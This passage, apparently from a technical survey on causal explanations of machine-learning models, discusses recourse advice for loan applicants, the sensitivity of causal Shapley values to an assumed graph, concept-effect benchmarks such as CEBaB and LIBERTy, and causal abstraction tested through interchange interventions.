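The fourth row shows a problem that Beckers raises. An applicant who is told only that an income of 56.25 is enough may conclude that her savings don't matter and spend some of them. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to list the variables it holds fixed and the ones nobody should interfere with. This applicant would be told that she would have been approved with an income of 56.25 instead of 50, provided she kept saving as before.

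Approved applicants can need advice too. Suppose an applicant has an income of 110 and savings of 83, with 33 of the savings coming from her income and 50 from other sources. The bank would approve her even if she earned nothing, because savings of 50 are enough. No change to her income alone would reverse the decision, so her income alone can't provide a counterfactual explanation. But an income of 110 guarantees approval whatever her savings are, and an income of 90 would not. Under Beckers's definition of an actual cause, which differs from Halpern's, her income being 110 rather than 90 is therefore a cause of the approval. This is useful to know if she wants to change jobs and spend her savings.

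All of this advice depends on the assumed effect of income on savings, so it can be useless if the causal graph is wrong. A pay rise increases income at once but savings only over time, so an applicant who returns to the bank the day after a rise of 6.25 will still fall short.

### Changing the decision but not the outcome

The bank's rule is meant to predict repayment, so an action can change the decision without making repayment more likely. In Beckers's loan example, people with very high savings rent a safety deposit box. If a bank's model had learned to associate the box with reliability, a refused applicant could rent one and get the loan without being any more able to repay it. A correct causal graph of the features doesn't prevent this, because renting a box does change the model's decision.

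The same problem arises for the applicant with a score of 90. She could reach 100 without earning more by adding 5 to her savings. Suppose savings predict repayment mainly because careful people save more. If she borrows the 5 from her brother and puts it in her account, the bank will approve her, but she will be no more careful and will have a new debt. A higher income would be more likely to help her repay.

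One can reply that the applicant asked how to get the loan, not how to become a better borrower. This is persuasive if she would have repaid the loan anyway, because renting a box then corrects the bank's mistake at little cost. It is much less persuasive if she is likely to default, since a default could harm her as well as the bank.

Another reply is to recommend only actions that also make repayment more likely. This would exclude the deposit box and the brother's money, but it requires more causal knowledge. Someone has to add repayment to the graph and judge which features affect it and which only predict it. The bank's records show which borrowers repaid, but not whether they would have repaid with a different income or more savings. The records also usually contain no repayment history for the people the bank refused, who are the ones asking for advice.

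The bank could instead remove the features that people can change without becoming more likely to repay. Renting a box would then not improve an applicant's chances of getting a loan. But the model might become less accurate for people who rent boxes for ordinary reasons, and some useful features would be hard to classify. Savings, for example, can be a sign that someone is careful, but they can also help her through a month without pay. Removing them from the model would therefore discard information about a possible cause of repayment as well as a sign of it.

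Until the bank changes its model, it can at least tell applicants which actions would change its decision and, separately, which actions it expects to help them repay. To identify the first set of actions, the bank needs its decision rule and a causal model of the features. To identify the second, it also needs a causal model of repayment, and it should say so if it doesn't have one.

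## How explanations change when the assumed graph is wrong

The advice to earn 6.25 more assumed that the applicant's savings would rise with her income. If income does not affect savings, she will reapply with an income of 56.25 and savings of 20, score 96.25, and be refused again. The bank can't rule this out from its records, because income and savings would also vary together if savings raised income, or if something else, such as careful habits, raised both.

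Feature attributions have the same weakness. For the model 10·x₂, x₁ received 0, 5 or 10 points of asymmetric causal credit, depending only on the assumed graph. x₂ received at least 20 of the 30 points under all of these graphs, so a reader can rely on the claim that x₂ matters more, but not on any particular figure for x₁.

### An arrow with no effect

Adding an arrow when unsure whether it belongs isn't safe with asymmetric Shapley values, even though leaving it out is a stronger claim. Heskes and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a model that computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of two binary features, so its output is 1 when they differ. All four combinations of the features are equally common, so the average output is 1/2.

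Suppose the output to explain is 1. Knowing only one feature leaves the average at 1/2, and knowing both raises it to 1. Whichever feature comes second therefore gets the whole 1/2, and averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/4. Now add an arrow from x₁ to x₂ with a strength of zero, so that nothing about the data changes:

| Method | No arrow | Arrow from x₁ to x₂ with no effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
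| Symmetric causal | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Asymmetric causal | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 1/2) |

The asymmetric values jump because the arrow rules out the order in which x₂ comes first.

Weak arrows cause almost as much trouble. Suppose the two features match in 55% of cases instead of 50%, and we want to explain the output 0 for the case (0, 0). The formulas derived by Heskes and colleagues give symmetric values of (−0.25, −0.20) and asymmetric values of (0, −0.45) if the arrow runs from x₁ to x₂. Getting the direction wrong swaps the two numbers in each pair, which changes each symmetric value by 0.05 and each asymmetric value by 0.45.

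Heskes and colleagues conclude that symmetric values are much less sensitive to a misspecified causal model. This is true when effects are weak, but strong effects can change symmetric values considerably too. In the model 10·x₂, for example, x₁ gets either 5 points or 0, depending on the assumed graph. Some sensitivity is also desirable. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) argues that a method based on causal order should give a different answer when the order changes substantially. Asymmetric values seem reasonable when the order is certain, as with sex and education, but risky when it is a guess.

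### Credit scores under different graphs

Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, measured how much the graph matters for scores from LEWIS, an explanation system from 2021. A feature's score is the largest change in the probability of a favourable prediction that someone could produce by setting the feature to a different value. They began with five structures, each with two features, X and Z, and an outcome, Y. With linear effects, the average scores were:

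| Structure | Score of X | Score of Z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X and Z both affect Y, Z more strongly | 0.367 | 0.999 |
| X affects Z, which affects Y | 0.498 | 0.999 |
| X affects both Z and Y, and Z affects Y | 0.999 | 0.325 |
| X is unrelated to Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z affects both X and Y | 0 | 1 |

In the last structure, X varies with Y but scores zero, because setting X would not change Y. However, Takahashi and colleagues generated new data and trained a new model for each structure, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the graph.

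Their second experiment does. They generated data from a known graph with seven features and an outcome, then computed the scores with graphs from several discovery algorithms and with no graph at all, which treats observing a value as equivalent to setting it. Where the PC algorithm left the direction of an arrow open, they tried the possible directions and recorded the results that ranked the features most and least accurately. The average errors over 100 trials, for linear effects, included:

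| Graph | Error with uniform noise | Error with bell-curve noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.171 | 0.191 |
| DirectLiNGAM | 0.003 | 0.361 |
| PC, best directions | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| PC, worst directions | 0.070 | 0.101 |

(For the PC results in this table, the researchers told the algorithm that the outcome causes none of the features.)

DirectLiNGAM assumes that the noise does not follow a bell curve. Its graph was almost perfect for the purpose when that assumption held, but worse than using no graph when the noise did follow a bell curve. Takahashi and colleagues describe another algorithm, NOTEARS, as consistently accurate, although without prior information it had the largest error of any method on the bell-curve data, at 0.416.

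The two PC rows come closest to isolating the graph's effect on the error, since they differ only in arrows whose direction the algorithm could not determine. With bell-curve noise, the worst choice of directions produced more than eleven times the error of the best. An analyst with real data can't find the best directions by comparing errors, because measuring the error requires knowing the true scores.

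Takahashi and colleagues then explained a model of credit ratings for 14,018 business customers of Shiga Bank in Japan. They assumed that a firm's industry affects its capital, number of employees, sales and balance sheet total, and used DirectLiNGAM to find the other arrows. Industry received the highest score. Without a graph, all the scores were lower, especially capital's, which they say contradicts knowledge of the field. But nobody knows the true scores for these firms, and industry came first partly because the researchers had assumed it affects everything else. The study shows that the choice of graph matters for a real credit model, but gives only weak evidence that this graph is right.

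Few papers have measured how explanations change when the assumed graph is wrong. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* reports that attributions for a census income model changed when a detailed graph replaced a coarse ordering. Witter and colleagues leave sensitivity to a wrong graph for future work, as does *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), which assumes that the causal model is available.

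### Hidden causes and effects that data can't settle

In the invented records of 800 loan applicants, 300 of the 400 people with secure jobs had a high income, compared with 100 of the 400 with insecure jobs. Suppose the bank's model approves everyone with a high income and nobody else. To explain its approval of an applicant with a secure job and a high income, we divide the difference between the prediction for that applicant, 1, and the average prediction, 0.5, between job and income.

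The causal Shapley values depend on what share of applicants would have a high income if everyone had a secure job. If job affects income and nothing hidden affects both, that share is 75%, the same as among applicants who already have secure jobs. If education accounts for the whole association between job and income, the share stays at its current 50%.

Education could also account for part of the association, or conceal an effect in the opposite direction. The records show what people with secure jobs earn in those jobs, but not what the other 400 would earn in them. If everyone had a secure job, the share with a high income would be 37.5% (300 of 800) if none of those 400 had a high income, and 87.5% (700 of 800) if all of them did.

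| Assumption | Share with a high income if everyone had a secure job | Credit to job | Credit to income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden common cause | 75% | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| A hidden cause explains the whole association | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nothing assumed about hidden causes | 37.5% to 87.5% | −0.0625 to 0.1875 | 0.3125 to 0.5625 |
| The same, but a secure job never lowers anyone's income | 50% to 87.5% | 0 to 0.1875 | 0.3125 to 0.5 |

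Without an assumption about hidden causes, we can't say whether the job counted for or against the applicant. Records of a million more applicants would let us estimate the ends of the range more precisely, but would not narrow it. The assumption in the last row does narrow the range, and it may be easier to defend than the claim that no hidden cause exists.

Witter and colleagues devised a check that tests each feature separately, and job would fail it here. They suggest assuming a particular form for the equations or adding an instrument, which is a variable that affects the feature and affects the outcome only through that feature. A lottery for places in a job scheme might serve as an instrument.

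Estimates can stay accurate even when a common cause is hidden. Parafita and colleagues repeated their simulation after hiding a common cause of two variables, and their flexible causal models still estimated the do-Shapley values well. The effects in that graph remained identifiable without the hidden variable. But the models again had the correct graph, which showed that those two variables shared a hidden cause.

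### What would have happened to one person

Even a perfect experiment may not settle a counterfactual question. Suppose a bank randomly assigns half its applicants to a budgeting course, then approves 50% of those who took it and 50% of those who didn't. The course may make no difference to anyone, or it may reverse every applicant's outcome, so that those who would have been rejected are approved and those who would have been approved are rejected. Both possibilities fit the results exactly, but only under the second would the course have helped an applicant who skipped it and was rejected.

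Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, construct a similar pair of models with three variables. They conclude that, in general, nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, regardless of the amount or type of data, unless the action affects no other feature.

Two methods advise loan applicants on how to get approved, without guaranteeing that the advice will work. The first considers many possible equations for each feature instead of one. It recommends an action only if the expected approval score exceeds the bank's threshold by a margin, which can grow with the uncertainty about the result. It assumes that the noise is additive and follows a bell curve. The second method drops these assumptions and estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. In tests on simulated and partly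 simulated loan data, both gave more reliable advice than methods that fitted a single set of equations.

The second method, though, estimates an action's effect on similar people, and an action that helps most of them may still fail for this applicant. Both methods also assume that the causal graph is known, so neither protects against an arrow in the wrong direction.

### Reporting a range or an average

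An analyst who can't decide between graphs can compute the explanation under each and report the range, though there may be many graphs. The seven bicycle rental features have 7! = 5,040 orderings, and each can fit the records equally well if every pair of features is connected. Putting trend before season and season before weather leaves 1! × 2! × 4! = 48 orderings, which is a manageable number.

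But a range covers only the graphs on the list. None of the 48 graphs here includes a hidden common cause, though Heskes and colleagues assumed one for the two season features. A narrow range could therefore give readers too much confidence.

Averaging over graphs produces a single number but hides the disagreement between them. If an analyst gives equal weight to "x₁ affects x₂" and "x₂ affects x₁" in the model 10·x₂, the asymmetric credits of 10 and 0 average to 5. This is also the answer for two features that affect each other, a case the analyst may consider impossible. The weights are also a causal prior, and equal weights don't mean that each graph is equally likely to be true.

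### Advice that works under several graphs

Different graphs can lead to the same recourse recommendation. For example, the refused applicant can get her loan by raising her income by 10 whether her savings rise or stay the same, but not if she lives in the expensive city.

She could also change both features, to an income of 52 and savings of 24. The arrow between them would then not matter, because she would have set everything the bank's rule uses. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a mortgage applicant, whose savings might reduce her debt or whose debt might prevent her from saving. The smallest change that works under each graph fails under the other, but setting both savings and debt works under both.

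There may be no action that succeeds under every graph. If the bank looked only at savings and the applicant could change only her income, nothing she did would help under a graph where savings affect income but not the reverse. Li and colleagues therefore offer two methods. Worst-Case Recourse looks for the least demanding action that succeeds under every graph on a list. Graph-Weighted Recourse gives each graph a weight and requires the action to succeed only under graphs that make up a chosen share of the total weight.

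One example, designed to make agreement difficult, uses 20 possible graphs and 100 applicants. All 100 applicants had an action that succeeded under at least 60% of the graphs. At 80%, 95 applicants had such an action, and at 90%, 38 did.

Relaxing the requirement has a cost. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 people, it changed the results as follows:

| | Success required under every graph | Relaxed requirement |
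| --- | --- | --- |
| People who received a recommendation | 341 | 436 |
| Recommendations that worked in the true model | 251 | 184 |
| Success rate | 74% | 42% |

More people received advice, but fewer got a favourable decision. This is probably because the method always picks the easiest action that meets the requirement, so relaxing the requirement also weakens the advice given to people who have a more robust option. A lender could avoid some of this harm by relaxing the requirement only for people who would otherwise receive no recommendation.

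Even the stricter method failed for 90 of the 341 people. It estimates the equations for each graph from data, and an action can succeed in every estimated model but fail in the real one. Li and colleagues also start from a given set of candidate graphs and leave finding them to others. If the true graph is missing from the set, an action that succeeds under every candidate may still fail.

### What to disclose about the graph

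Readers can judge a causal explanation only if they know which assumptions it depends on. Someone who publishes one should state:

- where each arrow or ordering came from, such as known dates, an experiment, an expert, a discovery algorithm or a language model
- the reasons for leaving out arrows and hidden common causes
- whether the graph and the data determine the required effects, and the bounds if they don't
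- the exact method, since symmetric and asymmetric values can respond very differently to the same arrow
- the results under the most plausible alternative graphs, and which conclusions hold under all of them.

A loan applicant needs much less detail. The bank could tell her what income she needs if her savings rise with it, and what higher income she needs if they don't.

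## Measuring the effect of human concepts on text and image models

A loan model has an input for income, so anyone can change the income and run the model again. The input to a CV-screening model is words, and the input to an X-ray model is pixels, so neither has an input for work experience or for fluid around the lungs.

Words and pixels make poor units for an explanation, even though they do cause the output. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, point out that changing one background pixel may not affect a model's label for a photograph, while changing the whole background can. They also ran SHAP and LIME, another popular attribution method, on a bird classifier. Both highlighted parts of the bird, but we can't tell from a highlighted wing whether the classifier responds to the wing's shape or its pattern.

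An explanation of a text or image model can use concepts, which are properties that a person names, such as wing shape or the education mentioned in a CV. This makes the explanation easier to understand, but someone has to decide what the text or image would look like if the concept were different. The list of concepts may also leave out something that affects the output, which can't happen when an explanation covers every pixel.

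### Defining a concept effect

Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the average concept effect as the difference that setting a concept makes to a model's average output:

average concept effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Here X is the image or text, f is the model, and c and c′ are two values of the concept C. The averages depend on how concepts give rise to images or texts, so someone has to specify or approximate that process. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, also use an individual concept effect for a single text x:

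individual concept effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), noise = ε] − f(x)

Here ε is the noise that helped produce the original text, so this is a counterfactual like the one for the winter day in the bicycle city.

Suppose a model scores CVs, and we want the effect of having a degree. Here is an SCM with invented numbers:

- older = 1 for half of the applicants and 0 for the rest
- degree = 1 for 25% of older applicants and 75% of younger ones, and 0 otherwise
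- seniority = older + degree + noise
- score = 30 + 10 × degree + 15 × seniority

Age is a confounder here, and seniority is a mediator.

| Comparison | Difference in score |
| --- | --- |
| Change the degree, keep the age and let seniority respond | 25 |
| Change the degree and keep everything else | 10 |
| Compare existing CVs with and without a degree | 17.5 |

The first row is the concept effect, made up of 10 points directly and 15 through one extra level of seniority. The second row leaves out the mediator, seniority, so it measures only the direct effect. In the third row, the applicants with degrees are younger on average, which cancels half of their advantage in seniority. An edit that measures the total effect of a degree therefore has to keep the applicant's age and rewrite the job history. The editor needs a causal prior to know which details to keep and which to rewrite.

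Even with the right prior, the same concept change can be worded in many ways. To change a patient's gender in a medical note, one could replace "he" with "she", "man" with "woman", or one first name with another. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that if the model responds differently to these versions, gender has no single well-defined effect. It proposes checking whether the effect is larger than that of a neutral paraphrase. If changing the gender moves a score by 3 points and a neutral paraphrase moves it just as much, the 3 points are not evidence that gender matters. The check is also useful for comparing concept effects with the reasons a language model gives for its answers.

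### Edits, matches and erasure

The most direct way to estimate a concept effect is to ask people to edit the text. The benchmark *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) pairs restaurant reviews with versions in which people changed one concept. The difference between a model's outputs for the two versions estimates the individual concept effect.

A language model can write the edits instead. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompt a model to change a given concept while keeping its confounders the same. This worked very well in their tests, but it requires running a language model for every new explanation.

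Their alternative, matching, takes fewer resources. It finds a similar existing text that already has the desired value of the concept. The result depends on what counts as similar. In the CV example, comparing applicants of the same age gives the total effect of 25 on average, while also matching them on seniority gives the direct effect of 10.

A third approach changes the network's activations instead of the text. LEACE, a method that Toker and colleagues tested, removes all the information about a concept that a linear function could read from the activations, and then compares the output before and after. This requires access to the network's internals. It also makes sense only for concepts that can be absent, such as a headache in a list of symptoms. Erasing a person's age doesn't make the person older or younger, so it can't estimate the effect of either change. (Concept bottleneck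 models make the concepts an explicit stage of the network, but this requires training a new model.)

### Adding a causal model to an image classifier

Nobody can edit a photograph by changing a word, so images need another way to turn concepts into inputs. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, combine three components:

- an SCM of the concepts, which determines how other concepts respond when one changes
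- a mapping that turns the concepts, together with everything else in the image, into pixels
- the classifier, which they treat as a black box.

The researchers tested this on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "young", "attractive" and "wearing makeup". They explained one classifier that predicts whether a person is young and another that predicts whether a person is attractive. For the mapping, they used StarGAN, a neural network that edits photographs. They built the causal graph mainly from correlations in the labels, used a language model to choose the directions of the arrows, and ruled out some links themselves.

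The measure is the probability of sufficiency, the probability that changing a concept would have been enough to change the prediction. For young women without makeup whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, the probability that makeup would change the label was 0.410. Treating the concepts as independent lowered the estimate to 0.353. The estimates differ because the graph has arrows from makeup to a pointy nose and arched eyebrows, so adding makeup can also change how those features look.

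They also considered every SCM consistent with the graph and the data, which gave a range from 0.401 to 0.442. The range excludes 0.353, but all of these SCMs include the arrows from makeup.

The image editor may be a bigger source of error than the graph. Adding grey hair changed 32% of the "young" predictions to "old" (58% for men and 18% for women). But the edited images with grey hair were visibly worse, and Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed. The editor also represents age only as young or old. When it is supposed to add grey hair to a person near the boundary without changing their age, it may also make the face look younger. The explanation then attributes the combined effect of both changes to the hair.

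### Removing concepts from images

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, do without a causal graph or a fixed list of concepts. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model that can process images lists the concepts it finds in a picture, such as "beak" and "feathers".
2. A second model marks the pixels that show each concept.
3. A third model removes those pixels and fills the gap to match the surroundings.
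4. The concept's score is the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence in its original prediction.

For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, removing one of OCCAM's concepts reduced confidence by 47% on average, compared with 44% for CE-FAM, which uses the classifier's internals to locate concepts. Removing the most influential concept in each image reduced confidence by 94% with OCCAM and 84% with CE-FAM. OCCAM found usable concepts in 99.6% of images and CE-FAM in 82%.

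However, removing a larger part of an image will usually reduce confidence more. The comparison excluded regions that covered at least 99% of the image but did not otherwise adjust for size, so OCCAM may have found larger regions rather than more important concepts. Similarly, a summary of its results for one bird class concludes that the classifier relies heavily on "parrot" and "tropical bird" but little on the beak or eye, although removing the parrot also removes its beak and eye.

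OCCAM removes a concept from an image and keeps the rest as it was, so its scores don't include the effects a concept has through other concepts. Removing a concept is also different from changing it to another value. For SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, OCCAM identified "youth" as one of the main concepts behind the label "volleyball". Removing "youth" presumably removes the young players, so we can't tell from the score how SigLIP would label a picture of older people playing volleyball.

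### Learning a graph when concepts are missing

Both image methods require running the classifier on edited pictures, but an outside auditor may have only a set of pictures, some labels for their features and the model's predictions. Sani and colleagues designed their method for this situation, and it also allows for relevant features that nobody has labelled.

Such omissions can mislead even a causal method. Sani and colleagues give an example with three features in which the model's output depends on the first. Leaving out the third can make the first feature's causal Shapley value zero for a case where the correct value is nonzero.

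Their solution is to run FCI, a causal discovery algorithm related to PC, on the features and the predictions. The only causal prior they impose is that a prediction can't cause what is in the picture. FCI can return three kinds of link between a feature and the prediction:

- feature → prediction: the feature affects the prediction
- feature ↔ prediction: a hidden common cause links them, and the feature has no effect on the prediction
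- feature o→ prediction: the feature may affect the prediction, but a hidden common cause may be involved.

The researchers tested this on generated pictures of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. They built the classifier so that only the bars affected its output. Horizontal bars and circles both made triangles more likely to appear, so triangles were correlated with the output without affecting it. They then withheld the labels for horizontal bars.

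FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the output and triangles as linked to it only by a hidden cause. It could rule out triangles as a cause because circles make triangles more likely. If triangles affected the output, circles should have been correlated with the output too, but they weren't. Without the circles, or something else that affects only triangles, FCI could not have ruled out triangles from the data.

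Sani and colleagues then applied the method to two real classifiers. For a bird classifier with 87% accuracy, the possible causes that appeared most consistently across 50 resampled data sets were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For a pneumonia classifier with 75% accuracy, the most consistent were the X-ray findings atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion (fluid around the lungs).

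These results are plausible, but nobody knows the true causes of either classifier's output. In the X-ray data, the 120 pictures without pneumonia came from patients whose radiology reports listed no findings, so each of the seven findings in the study could appear only in pneumonia patients. This selection creates correlations between the findings and pneumonia that may not exist in a hospital, and the analysis did not model the selection. FCI also doesn't estimate the size of an effect, and it may return only uncertain links if the data can't rule out hidden causes.

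The method still needs people to choose and label the features. Sani and colleagues looked for automatic alternatives and found none suitable, because the features that computers extracted often meant nothing to people. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a language model for this. In its toy example, the model lists concepts, such as colour and firmness, that could separate descriptions of tasty papayas from the others. It then labels the texts, writes counterfactual versions and checks whether each edit changed the intended concept. The last step is to learn a causal graph. Starting an analysis this way takes much less work, but a concept that the model doesn't list will be missing from the graph, as would one that a person left out.

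### Two benchmarks, two rankings

CEBaB made it possible to compare explanation methods with measured concept effects. Many popular methods did no better than simple matching. When Gat and colleagues used CEBaB, edits by a language model gave the best explanations. But CEBaB's reviews are short, it covers only four concepts, and the effects it treats as true come from people's edits.

Toker and colleagues built LIBERTy to have exact answers. They wrote an SCM for each of three data sets:

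- interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts workplace violence
- posts on a medical forum, from which it predicts a disease
- personal statements by job applicants, from which it predicts how well qualified they are.

Each structural causal model (SCM) has at least eight concepts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, uses a template and some invented personal details to turn the concepts' values into a text. To create a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, update the others according to the SCM, and generate the text again with the same template and details. They also turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's word choice so that nothing else in the process changes.

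In one interview, changing a nurse called James from male to female also moves the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care. This happens because the SCM gives each department a number from 0 to 3 and computes:

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3

James is male (1) and African American (0). If the noise is 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2 (the psychiatric department). For a woman with the same noise, the sum is 1.2, which rounds to 1 (intensive care).

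The researchers tested eight explanation methods on five models. Seven of the methods can explain individual predictions, and their average results were:

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error | Order-faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FT Match | Finds similar texts with a network trained on the same prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Finds texts with similar estimated concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
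| Approx | Finds texts whose other estimated concepts are the same, with at most one exception | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | Finds similar texts with a general model of sentence meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| PT Match | Finds similar texts with a general language network | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Language-model edits | Asks Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data only) | Erases the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

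The error is the distance from the true effects, so 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly picks which of two concept changes has the larger effect on a predicted probability. A perfect score is 1 and guessing would score about 0.5, so the language-model edits were useless for ranking concepts.

FT Match had an advantage that may not apply to other models. It compares texts using a DeBERTa network trained for the task, and one of the five explained models was also a DeBERTa network trained for that task. FT Match had an error of only 0.16 on that model but 0.48 on GPT-4o, not much better than the 0.52 for ConVecs. Language-model edits did worse than both on GPT-4o, with an error of 0.58.

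### Why the language-model edits fell behind

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the source of the correct answers. A language model scores well on CEBaB by editing a review as a person would, but to score well on LIBERTy it would have to know the SCM. Without that knowledge, an editor changing James's gender has no reason to also move him to another department. Matching has an advantage because its candidate texts come from the same SCM, so the women in them work in the departments where the SCM tends to put women.

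This is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit all of the results. Approx looks for texts in which every other concept is the same, so it mostly misses effects through mediators, yet it did much better than the edits. Toker and colleagues also compared four prompts for the edits on the job applications. A prompt telling Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed gave an error of 0.54 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58. A second prompt, which told Gemini which concepts were mediators and asked it to fix only the confounders, gave an error of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.54. They describe the second prompt as the best and used it in the main comparison, although the first did better on both measures in their own results. The difference is too small to change the ranking, but it suggests that letting Gemini guess at the mediators did more harm than good.

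Another possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the original texts, the correct counterfactuals and all the candidate matches, while Gemini wrote the edits. The explained models may have reacted to the change in style as well as the change in the concept. Having GPT-4o write the edits would help test this.

The two benchmarks may also test for different effects. Moving James to intensive care is right if we want the total effect of gender in LIBERTy's invented world, but not if we want to know how the model responds to the mention of gender when everything else in the interview stays the same. A discrimination audit may need both figures, so a poor score on LIBERTy isn't a reason to stop using edits to measure the response to the mention alone.

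### What an invented world can test

LIBERTy can also measure how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were not trained on the invented data, responded less to race, gender and age than the other three models. They suggest that developers deliberately reduced this sensitivity after initial training. Some figures fit this explanation. For example, changing gender in the job applications moved GPT-4o's predicted probabilities by a total of 0.208, compared with 0.361 for Qwen 2.5, a small model trained on the data.

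But GPT-4o had the strongest response of any model to a nurse's race, at 0.724, compared with a true effect of 0.484 in the SCM. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were also less sensitive than the trained models to headaches and general weakness in the medical posts, and developers have no obvious reason to suppress that sensitivity. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that the two models could not have learned the invented effects. All five models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

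Toker and colleagues argue that their SCMs don't need to be realistic, because a faithful explanation has to match the model and not the world. This is a good defence of the scores themselves. If a model's output changes when James, a nurse, becomes a woman in intensive care, that change is real, even though the rule that assigns departments oddly treats race as a quantity from 0 to 3, with Hispanic nurses at 1 and Asian nurses at 3.

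It is less clear that the methods would rank the same on real texts. In the example interview, the interviewer asks the nurse directly for gender, age and race, which makes it easy to find texts with matching concepts. A real CV may only hint at these traits. Human readers identified 94% of the intended concept values in LIBERTy's texts overall, but only 85% in the job applications.

LIBERTy's designers also know every concept that affects a text, apart from the templates and personal details, which they sample separately. Researchers have no complete list of these concepts for real texts, and matching can fail badly if it ignores an unidentified confounder. The designers could test for this by withholding one of the concepts from the explanation methods, as Sani and colleagues did with the horizontal bars.

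## Testing whether a network follows a hypothesised sequence of steps

A concept effect shows that a property of the input affects the output, but not what the network does in between. Inputs and outputs alone can't reveal, for example, the order in which a network adds three numbers, so to learn its steps, a researcher has to intervene on its internal state.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, do this in three stages:

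1. Write down a hypothesised algorithm, a small causal model of the steps.
2. Look for an alignment map, which says which part of the network's internal state stands for which variable of the algorithm.
3. Intervene on that part of the network and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

If the network and the algorithm match under every such intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The human assumption enters at the first stage, when researchers choose candidate algorithms. Geiger and colleagues suggest taking them from linguistics and cognitive science, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has a systematic method for choosing which ones to test.

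Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the requirement as an equation:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention into one on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating its resulting state must give the same values as running the algorithm under the translated intervention.

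The algorithm can be much simpler than the network because it doesn't have to account for every activation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses a definition in which each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of network variables, and an optional extra group corresponds to no variable of the algorithm.

### The addition example

Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first forms s = x + y and then adds z, and that a particular location in the network stores s. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs, a base and a source:

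1. Run the network on the source, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at the location.
2. Run it on the base, (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at the location with the recorded ones.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's. The algorithm takes s = 4 + 5 = 9 from the source and z = 3 from the base, so the network should output 12 instead of its usual 6.

Any other output would refute the hypothesis about this location, though the network might still store s somewhere else. An output of 12 is less informative than it seems, because two rival hypotheses also predict it. If the location stores y + z, it supplies 11 from the source and the network adds x = 1 from the base. If it stores x + z, it supplies 10 and the network adds y = 2. Other sources separate the hypotheses:

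| What the location stores | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (8, 5, 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x + y | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| x only | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If x, y and z are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source. If the location really stores y + z, the hypothesis that it stores x + y predicts the right output only when x − z is the same in the base and the source. This holds for 67,000 pairs, so the IIA is 6.7%.

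Even an IIA of 100% would not show that the location stores a single number, s. It could store x and y separately, and the network could add all three numbers at the end. Replacing both x and y would still give 12. To find out, the researcher can try to replace only the part that stores x, which would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the location stores only the sum, the researcher will not be able to replace x alone.

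Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The hypothesised algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step, following a tree. BERT, a language network, got 88% of the hardest test right, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. The interventions indicated that BERT partly followed the algorithm and that the LSTM did not. BERT may have done well because it had learned something like the tree, but comparing two networks can't establish this.

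### Learning the alignment map

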